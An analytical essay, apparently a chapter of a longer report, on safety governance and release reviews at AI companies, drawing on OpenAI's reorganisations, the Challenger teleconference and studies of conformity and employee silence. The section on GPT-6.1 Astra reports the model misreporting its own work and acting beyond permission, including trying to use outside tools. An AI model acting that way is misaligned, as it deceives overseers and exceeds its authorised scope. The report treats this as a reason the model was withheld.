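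Critics worried in 2024 that Altman was too close to safety. He is now further away, and both arrangements have drawbacks. A chief executive who is raising money has a strong reason to launch products, and an indirect reporting line gives him less control over the people who might object. But under OpenAI's published framework, he or his delegate still makes the final release decision, and two managers now stand between him and Jain. If each manager passed on a warning with probability 0.7, it would reach him about half the time.

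The Safety Advisory Group provides a second route by sending its recommendations to leadership. How well this works depends partly on who runs the group. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW added the denial above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before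 publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides describe senior staff in existing teams taking responsibility for particular dangers, but disagree about whether those people still make up a Preparedness team. Scandinaro had moved to a narrower job on the implications of self-improving AI. Nobody appears to have been laid off.

Part of the arrangement was already in place in April 2025, when OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams. The 2026 change may therefore have mattered less than the first reports implied. Or, worse, OpenAI may have had no strong central team for more than a year.

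TNW's main worry was that no single team now sees all the risks together. Suppose the cyber team finds that a model can break into most company networks but can't plan a long campaign alone, while the self-improvement team finds that the same model can write itself better planning software. Each result might fall below that team's threshold, even though the two abilities together would be alarming. OpenAI could answer that Jain receives both findings, but she would still need enough time and technical help to notice the connection.

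OpenAI also held back its next model, Astra, in August, after it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability. Evidently, the company could still hold back a model over safety concerns after the reorganisation. But one case doesn't show that the new arrangement is as good as the old one, particularly since OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

### Altman's explanation and the other reasons for leaving

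Altman attributed the loss of safety researchers partly to temperament when he told the New Yorker about his "vibes". According to The Decoder, he also said that some people want a leader who is certain of his views and never changes them, but that the field changes very fast.

This explanation is probably partly right, since people do leave bosses whose judgement they distrust. But Leike had complained about access to chips, and Altman's temperament would explain that complaint only if it affected who got them. The explanation is also less reassuring than Altman may have intended, because a company can lose its critics this way even if its leader never chooses anyone for loyalty.

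The departures of 2026 had several possible causes. A source told Axios that people saw OpenAI's executive departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The article was mainly about sales and operations executives, so it is unclear whether the source also meant the safety leaders. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* claims that those who left safety posts all cited some version of the same mismatch between structure and mission, but it quotes none of them saying so. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* calls the pattern of departures notable but says it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement without evidence.

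OpenAI was also losing many other executives at the time. Business Insider had counted 14 executive departures in 2026 by late August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), so three or four departures from safety posts are only weak evidence of a campaign against safety. Altman told TIME that getting AI safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, and OpenAI froze or slowed some of its research that summer. But by October, relations with some safety staff were bad enough that OpenAI dismissed three researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

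### Recruitment from one community

A company could try to avoid these problems by filling its safety posts with people who cared about AI risk long before such work paid well. Many of those people know one another. A large share of the early money and staff for AI safety came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good. Some of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

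Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI. After spending time at the company in 2023, Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that some of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists and that much of its start-up funding came from rich supporters of the movement. The first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust included Zach Robinson, who ran an effective altruist charity, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Christiano had also founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, an independent organisation that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

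Safety researchers and their funders sometimes have very close ties. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He took a seat on OpenAI's board, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic, where she is president.

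Most of these people have never acted as a bloc, so none of this makes effective altruism a faction. The label may also be out of date. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with it. New trustees have also come from other fields. Richard Fontaine, for example, heads a national security think tank.

Shared background can make a safety team better. People who have argued about AI risk for ten years don't need to persuade each other that it deserves attention, and a tester may find it easier to call an old friend at another company than to write to a stranger. They may also be harder to corrupt, because someone whose friends would be appalled if she hid a dangerous result has a reason to report it that her employer can't easily remove. When Anthropic was founded, few people outside these circles had spent much time on the problem, so a wider search might have found less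 knowledgeable staff.

The main cost is that people who learned to think about a danger together may overlook the same things. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time. Now suppose that one fault in ten is of a kind that nobody in their community thinks about, so all of them miss it. For each reviewer still to miss 20% of faults overall, she must miss one in nine of the rest. The chance that all three miss a fault is then

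$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

Each reviewer is as good as before, but together they now miss a fault about 10% of the time, roughly 13 times as often. A company that hires a fourth reviewer from the same circle gains almost nothing. A somewhat weaker reviewer from banking security or hospital safety might help much more.

Friendship or the hope of a job may also make an outside evaluator gentler. John Schulman, the co-founder who led alignment at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, and Scandinaro moved the other way. An evaluator who writes a harsh report on either company may be criticising a friend or a future boss. There is no good evidence that this has softened any evaluation, though an outsider has no easy way to check. Some of Anthropic's most persistent critics come from the same circles.

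A narrow community is also easy to dismiss. Two of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and some of his supporters blamed the movement for the crisis, although the directors' main complaint was about Altman's honesty. Disclosure like Open Philanthropy's lets readers judge such ties for themselves, but only people from outside the community can add the missing points of view.

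### Independent safety teams or embedded ones

The case for an independent safety team starts with the claim that people who build a model have reasons to underrate its dangers, since they want their work to succeed and may own shares in the company. A tester who depends on them for pay, promotion or chips will be tempted to soften her findings. If she answers to someone else, she can report everything she finds, so the company should separate her from the teams she checks.

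A separate reporting line does not by itself make a tester independent. Every line inside a company eventually reaches the chief executive, who can cut a separate team's budget as easily as anyone else's. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own name and famous leaders, and its members still complained that they couldn't get enough chips. A separate team also has to know what to look for, and if engineers avoid its members, the team may report candidly but on the wrong dangers.

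Supporters of embedding safety researchers among engineers argue that many dangers come from choices made early in training, when changing course is fairly easy. An embedded researcher can hear about those choices at once, while a separate team may not see the model until the launch date is fixed. Several safety experts told The Information in 2024 that walling off Superalignment might have been a mistake, partly because it could set up an "us-versus-them dynamic". TNW adds that warnings sent to a central team can end up being filed without anyone acting on them.

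Even if true, these arguments show only that embedded staff will know more. Embedding will make models safer only if those staff are also willing to object to colleagues they eat lunch with and on whom their next promotion may depend. Chen's argument for involving them earlier in decisions doesn't address whether they would be. In the fruit-farm experiment described earlier, managers changed whom they favoured once a bonus changed what they gained from favouritism. A safety researcher whose bonus depends on a launch date might change her priorities too.

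A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates the disagreement. An embedded tester might notice 80% of dangerous faults but press her objection hard enough to get action on only half of those, so she stops 40%. A separate tester might notice only 50% but press hard enough to get action on 90% of those, so he stops 45%. Small changes in the figures would reverse the result, and nobody has published real ones for an AI company.

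The more useful comparison is with a tester who works beside the engineers but answers to someone else for her pay, budget and promotion. If she still notices 80% of the faults and pushes for fixes to 90% of those, she stops 72% of all faults. Some of that gain will probably disappear as she makes friends with the engineers. Even if she pushes for fixes to only 70% of the faults she notices, she stops 56%, which is better than either simple arrangement. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company, are one version of this idea, and NASA has tried another for about twenty years.

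### NASA's independent technical authority

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 found that NASA's shuttle managers controlled exceptions to technical requirements and were responsible for cost and schedule. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

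After a fatal accident, NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated his power to senior engineers who each covered one system or discipline. NASA also set up a separate engineering and safety centre in Virginia that could run its own tests. By 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA had already moved much of the technical authority to the engineering organisations at its field centres.

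Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues at MIT had examined the risks of the first design in 2005. They built a computer model of how the authority's credibility, staffing and workload might affect one another, and ran it under many assumptions. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk under control for a long time. In the rest, it quickly became effective and then collapsed, after which risk rose sharply. These proportions depend on the assumptions, so they aren't a forecast. But the collapse is plausible, because an authority's standing depends on its able engineers, and it loses them as its standing falls.

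In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia disaster, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because they worried that foam might break off one part of the fuel tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections but decided to launch. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision on that ground, and the shuttle returned safely.

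This was a clear improvement on 2003, because the objection came from named people and reached Griffin before he decided. Their independence gave the objectors a hearing, though not a veto, and Griffin could not claim afterwards that he hadn't known. The safe landing does not prove that he was right, since he may have been lucky.

The independent engineers' authority to object was much less useful in July 2013, when nobody recognised a problem. After a spacewalk, water turned up in the helmet of the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano, and the team blamed his drink bag. He went out again a week later, and more than a litre of water leaked into his helmet and nearly drowned him. NASA's investigators found that staff had come to regard small amounts of water in helmets as normal. Some were also reluctant to open a formal anomaly investigation because they expected it to take a lot of work.

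In 2006 independence helped people press an objection they already had, while in 2013 NASA needed somebody close to the work to ask where the water was coming from. NASA's later arrangement is meant to provide both. Engineers with technical authority work alongside a project, but the project doesn't fund their role, and they can take a disagreement up a separate reporting chain as far as the administrator.

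Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety and research teams have both answered to Chen, who would have to settle a dispute between them but is also responsible for the progress of the research. This arrangement keeps the teams close, as NASA's does, but separates them less, because NASA's two reporting chains meet at or near the top of the agency.

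## Release decisions

In a release review, the people who can stop a launch consider the safety team's findings. Written rules usually determine who makes the final decision, but much of the outcome depends on what people arrange before the meeting, and that is mostly when personal influence affects the decision.

### Dates, scope, invitations and the burden of proof

Suppose that a new version of the scheduling software at Ardley, the hypothetical company, has an undiscovered fault that double-books an operating theatre in one schedule out of 20. If the testers have time for 60 trial schedules, they have only a 5% chance of missing the fault (0.95⁶⁰). The head of product then promises the software to a hospital chain two weeks early. He doesn't ask anybody to lower their standards, but the testers now have time for only 20 trials, and their chance of missing the fault rises to 36%.

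Now suppose the 20 trials find nothing. Whether Ardley launches depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the testers have to show a fault to stop the launch, it goes ahead. If the head of product has to show with 95% confidence that any such fault affects fewer than one schedule in 20, he needs 59 clean trials, and the launch has to wait. The chair of the meeting can shift the burden to the testers without changing any rule, by asking a nervous tester whether she can prove that the software is dangerous.

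A head of product could avoid a release review by calling the new version a maintenance update. If he can't avoid it, he may still choose who attends. He might invite the test lead, who has read a one-page summary, and leave out the tester who ran the trials, giving the reasonable explanation that the meeting is short.

Suppose that, the day before a release review, someone who wants the release approved calls three of the five reviewers, and each says she has no objection. None of them has promised anything, but each would now find it embarrassing to object in front of the others. Such calls can be useful, since a reviewer may spot a problem while there is still time to fix it. They do more harm when the testers get no similar chance to make their case, or when a reviewer has a personal reason to please the caller.

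### Five votes and one opinion

Suppose that each of Ardley's five reviewers is right 70% of the time, whether the software is safe or dangerous, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

The panel is therefore right 84% of the time, more often than any of its members. The French mathematician Condorcet published this kind of argument for majority voting in 1785.

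If three of the five reviewers follow the head of product, who like each reviewer is right 70% of the time, the panel is also right 70% of the time, because those three always form a majority and the other two can't affect the result. If only two follow him and the other three judge independently, the panel is right 78% of the time.

A unanimous vote is also less reassuring when some reviewers follow someone else's lead. Suppose one launch in ten is dangerous. If five independent reviewers all vote in favour, the chance that the launch is dangerous falls to about one in 620. If three of the five are just following the head of product, it falls only to about one in 115, though the minutes would record the same unanimous vote.

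These figures assume that he honestly tries to judge the risk. If he always wants to launch, the panel approves everything. Because nine launches in ten are safe, it will be right 90% of the time, but it will never stop a dangerous one. A long run of successful launches is therefore poor evidence that a panel works.

Panel members who follow a colleague's lead need not be a faction. One may owe him her job, while another may sincerely think he knows the software best. Their deference is still a problem when the panel only gives advice, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does, because a chief executive who hears that all his advisers agree has to guess how many reached that view on their own.

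### The Challenger teleconference

The best-documented example of a pressured release review took place by telephone on 27 January 1986, the evening before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reconstructed the call from testimony later that year, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

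Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments, and cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to seal. The forecast for the launch was below freezing, far colder than for any earlier flight. Thiokol's engineers were worried, so the company arranged a conference call that evening. It linked 34 people at Thiokol, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

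The engineers had only a few hours to prepare. Their case relied heavily on a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Afterwards the engineer Roger Boisjoly found a lot of soot beyond the first ring, which meant that hot gas had leaked past it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, replied that the data did not prove that cold was to blame, since gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. He complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and asked whether it expected him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

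Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their evidence again, and none of the engineers argued for launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said that the managers would have to decide. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Only Mason, Lund and two other managers voted in the final poll. Lund changed his mind, and all four supported a launch.

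Kilminster returned to the call and read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody did. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it and faxed it from Utah. McDonald kept arguing against the launch, but Mulloy and Reinartz did not tell the more senior officials who made the final decision that Thiokol had at first recommended against launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

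Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their equipment was ready to fly, but Boisjoly told the commission that during this call the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. The engineers who knew the joints best had no vote. Lund had to decide in front of his boss, after hearing how unhappy his company's main customer was.

Better evidence was available that night. The engineers' charts mostly covered flights with damaged O-rings, and damage seemed to occur at all temperatures. The commission added the flights without damage. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley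 estimated from the earlier flights that the risk of a catastrophic O-ring failure at Challenger's launch temperature had been at least 13%.

### Accepted deviations or a knowing gamble

Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had spent years learning to accept damage to the O-rings. The original design did not allow for hot gas reaching them. When gas did reach them, engineers analysed the erosion, concluded that a safety margin remained and recommended further flights. Each safe return made the next damage look normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 the managers on the call believed that the joints were an acceptable risk, and Thiokol's own engineers had helped persuade them. Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to protect the schedule.

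The opposite view is that the managers understood the danger and took the risk. NASA had already postponed the Challenger launch several times, and Thiokol hoped to keep a valuable contract. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his superiors in July 1985 that a joint failure could cost lives. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position and recommended launching at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

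Vaughan's account is more convincing about NASA than about Thiokol's half-hour discussion in Utah. Mulloy and Hardy had little to gain from launching if they expected a failure, and Hardy said he would accept a refusal. Her theory explains why a warning that seems obvious now looked to them like a weak argument from familiar data. Thiokol's managers probably didn't expect a disaster either, but they had just heard their own engineers object to this launch, and they knew they were overriding the people best placed to predict one. Accepting past damage doesn't explain why they left those engineers out of the decision.

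Neither explanation relies much on factions. Thiokol's engineers agreed about the cold, but nobody has shown that they campaigned together for posts or resources. The four managers were simply the senior people in the room. Rank and a commercial relationship were enough to change the recommendation, so a company without factions could make the same mistake.

### Disputed approvals at OpenAI before November 2023

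Before the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed new models. Two accusations against Sam Altman concern this board.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

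Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, made the second accusation under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays The Verge's report of her video deposition, which lawyers played in court in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Murati said that Altman had incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said no.

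If Murati is right, this was an attempt to influence the review process by deciding what had to be reviewed. It would have depended on her trusting a colleague's account of what the lawyers had said, and a written opinion from the lawyers would have removed the need for that trust. The directors were in a similar position over the GPT-4 enhancements. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many company directors work part-time and rely on information from management, so they need an independent ally inside the company.

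Altman has not given a detailed public answer on the two approvals. When Musk's lawyer confronted him with directors' accusations of dishonesty, he neither admitted nor specifically denied them, and mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). OpenAI's later directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers defended him more firmly in *The Economist* in 2024, citing the law firm's review of his dismissal, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. But even if the law firm was right that safety concerns had not made his removal necessary, Altman could still have misreported an approval.

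The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing company, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes it less likely that she invented the story to harm him. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, said, like Toner, that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman said about the safety board.

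In December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI published clearer rules that divided powers among advisers, leadership and the board much as its 2025 framework does. According to Firstpost, OpenAI could release only models whose risk it rated "low" or "medium".

### GPT-4o's compressed tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. That July *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. An anonymous source told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. In September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a later analysis had found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards.

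OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. An employee who worked on the tests told the newspaper that they were sufficient, though the schedule was tight. OpenAI's assessment, published in August, rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", which its rules allowed.

The release therefore probably complied with the rules. The order of events is more worrying, because fixing the date first makes it harder for a tester to ask for another week. At Ardley, a similar change raised the chance of missing a fault from 5% to 36%, though OpenAI's figures could be very different. The reports attribute the date to OpenAI's leaders and to competition with Google, and nothing in them suggests that friendships or factions played a part.

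### Google's review of Bard

Google had a similar dispute over its chatbot Bard in March 2023. ChatGPT had been out for less than four months, and Google had said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, as Schuett and colleagues note. *The New York Times* reported that April that two reviewers of Google's AI products had tried to recommend against releasing Bard. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who led the review group, altered their document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks.

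Gennai disputed this account. She told the newspaper that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in research, product and business, who approved a limited experimental launch.

If Gennai's account is correct, the senior leaders received a fuller list of risks than the reviewers had written, but they may not have learned that two reviewers thought Bard should wait. Limiting reviewers to describing risks makes some sense, since they may know little about a product's benefits. But it also lets whoever edits the document remove a recommendation against release, which is the sentence a busy executive would be most likely to notice.

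### GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek article relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, called this a rare case of a big AI developer abandoning a release over safety concerns.

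Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It did not always report accurately what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. Gangwar (2026) described these problems more dramatically in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honest communication (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

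The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch at OpenAI. The announcement also came at an inconvenient time, a day before the company's developer conference, where it had presented new models in the past. But OpenAI may have given up less than it seemed to. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* adds that more models were due soon. Altman had also just endorsed a call for slower development, and releasing a badly behaved model after a summer of incidents would have been very embarrassing.

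*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) identifies six kinds of reason why organisations abandon AI systems. Ethical concerns are only one of them, and others include cost, technical trouble and weak support from leaders. The findings come from a literature review, followed by an analysis of cases from a public incident database and a survey of practitioners. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is dangerous, but it is also a poor product that customers might reject, so a decision to withhold it would not necessarily show concern for safety.

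Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. OpenAI's published rules assigned it to the chief executive or his delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but Jain could have recommended it, or Altman could have decided before any formal review. It would be useful to know whether a senior person wanted to launch and was overruled. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, for reasons the company says were unrelated to raising concerns, addressed an open letter to the bodies they hold responsible for safety oversight. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, lists the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI has not said what part, if any, these bodies played in the decision. Jain's statements concern release to users, so they don't show whether OpenAI's own staff could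 still use the model.

### Written votes

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers write down their votes before anyone speaks. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the answers followed the actors, but people conformed much less when they wrote their answers privately.

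The US Food and Drug Administration has advisory committees of outside experts that recommend whether to approve new drugs. Their members used to vote one at a time. In 2007 the agency switched to simultaneous votes because it feared that early speakers were influencing later ones. The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord later found statistical signs of herding under the old procedure.

If a written vote at Ardley freed one of the three followers from the head of product's influence, the panel's accuracy would rise from 70% to 78%. Freeing a second would restore it to 84%. A written vote would not stop a reviewer from privately keeping a promise to vote with him.

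The chair should keep the votes sealed until the reviewers have discussed the evidence. In experiments published in 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. Groups are also bad at using facts that only one member knows. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer when the crucial facts were scattered among members than when everyone had them all. The tester who saw the double-booking therefore needs time to speak, whether or not she has a vote.

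### Recorded dissent and decision records

Before the 1986 Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers objected while the company had its call with NASA on mute, and the fax it then sent NASA did not mention that they still disagreed. If Thiokol had been required to send their objections with its recommendation, managers at NASA's Marshall center would have known that the engineers had not changed their minds. NASA did something similar in 2006, when its administrator approved a shuttle launch despite two recorded objections.

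Keeping too detailed a record of discussions can discourage people from disagreeing. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates learned that the public would be able to read transcripts of their meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that less experienced members conformed more, but also seemed to prepare better. A company could avoid some of the harm by recording each reviewer's conclusion and reasons without recording the discussion.

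In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that pressure to release quickly, together with documents that AI has helped to write, allows a decision-maker to approve a safety argument he doesn't understand. They propose that he sign a statement that his understanding is sufficient, and list what he doesn't understand and whether it matters. Others could then test whether he can explain the argument, use it to make predictions and revise it when challenged.

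The statement would make it harder for a chief executive to rely on a friend's assurance, because he would have to admit relying on it. But the evidence is limited. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company and on a published argument about AI risk, and they wrote the tests of understanding but had not yet given them to anyone. An executive in a hurry could also ask an assistant to write his statement.

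### Recusal

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision. OpenAI took a similar step in September 2024, when *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman, who had sat on the committee, was no longer a member, and Fortune (2024) described the change as seemingly a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. The change stopped him from reviewing his own decisions but not from making them.

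A study by Peter Lurie and colleagues of 221 FDA drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004 offers some evidence on how much recusal affects decisions. Conflicts of interest were common, but only 1% of committee members stepped aside because of one. Leaving out the votes of everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed the result of any. Recusal may matter more on a small panel, where one or two votes can decide the result.

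Excluding reviewers can also leave too few of them. If Ardley excludes the three who follow the head of product, it has two left. If either one can block a launch, they will stop 91% of dangerous launches but also 51% of safe ones. If both must agree to block it, they will stop only 9% of safe launches but just 49% of dangerous ones. Ardley would do better to replace the three than to leave their seats empty.

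Outside replacements would have fewer friends at the company but would depend more on what its managers chose to show them. Existing reviewers are harder to screen. Ardley can look up who owns its shares, but it probably won't learn that a reviewer has dinner with the head of product every Friday unless one of them mentions it.

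## Incident reporting and dissent

A review panel can judge only the faults reported to it. Before that, an employee has to notice a fault, decide that it matters and risk annoying her boss by reporting it. If she keeps quiet, usually nobody else finds out about the fault.

### Weighing up whether to speak

At Ardley, the hypothetical hospital software company, a tester finds a fault a week before a launch that everyone wants. Let $q$ be the chance that reporting it changes something, $V$ the value she puts on that change, $r$ the chance that somebody punishes her, and $C$ the cost of the punishment to her. She speaks if

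$$qV > rC$$

Suppose that $q$ is 0.1, and that $V$ is 100 and $C$ is 200 in the same units. The expected benefit of speaking is 10. If she puts the chance of reprisal at 3%, the expected loss is 6, and she reports the fault. At 8%, the expected loss is 16, and she keeps quiet. The loss equals the benefit at 5%, so a rumour about a colleague's missed promotion could be enough to keep her from reporting.

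Whether an employee reports a problem depends on how likely she thinks reprisal is. Staff can stay silent at a company that has never punished anyone if they believe a false rumour, and new employees can keep reporting problems at a company that does retaliate because they don't know about the reprisals.

Expecting a report to achieve nothing deters her in the same way as fear. If her last two reports led to nothing, she might lower $q$ to 0.05. The expected benefit is then 5, and she keeps quiet even though she still puts the risk of reprisal at only 3%. A manager can therefore silence her by not answering her emails.

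The figures are invented, and nobody does this calculation in practice. The model also leaves much of $V$ unexplained. Patients get most of the benefit of a working schedule while the tester bears the whole burden of reporting, so $V$ depends on how much she cares about people she will never meet.

### Why employees keep quiet

In a study published in 2003, the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer (30%), followed by fear of damaging a relationship (27.5%), a belief that speaking up would be futile (25%) and fear of retaliation (22.5%). The ranking is uncertain because the gap between the first and last reasons is only three people. But the answers suggest that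 promising not to dismiss people who raise concerns deals with only part of the problem.

Unreported errors also distort the figures that managers use to judge safety. In 1996 Amy Edmondson published a study of medication errors in eight nursing units at two American hospitals. Recorded error rates differed about tenfold between units, and were higher in units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships highly. Edmondson had expected the opposite. She suspected that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and ranked them by openness. His ranking closely matched the recorded rates.

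Edmondson studied only eight units and couldn't count the errors that nobody recorded. Her explanation is still more plausible than the alternative, that good managers cause mistakes. If one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, its record shows 16. A second unit that makes 40 errors and reports 20% of them shows eight, so it looks twice as safe even though it makes twice as many errors. A hospital that rewards low error counts would reward the second unit and give the first a reason to stop reporting.

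### The "club culture" at Bristol

The lawyer Ian Kennedy led a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and reported in 2001. He estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died there after open-heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. He described a "club culture" in which a few people held too much power.

In 1990 Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the hospital's chief executive, John Roylance, about the death rate, and he later collected figures on it with a colleague. Roylance thought that doctors should settle clinical matters among themselves. One of the two surgeons whose results were in doubt, James Wisheart, was also the hospital trust's medical director for part of this period, so a complaint about him made through the medical hierarchy would have gone to him.

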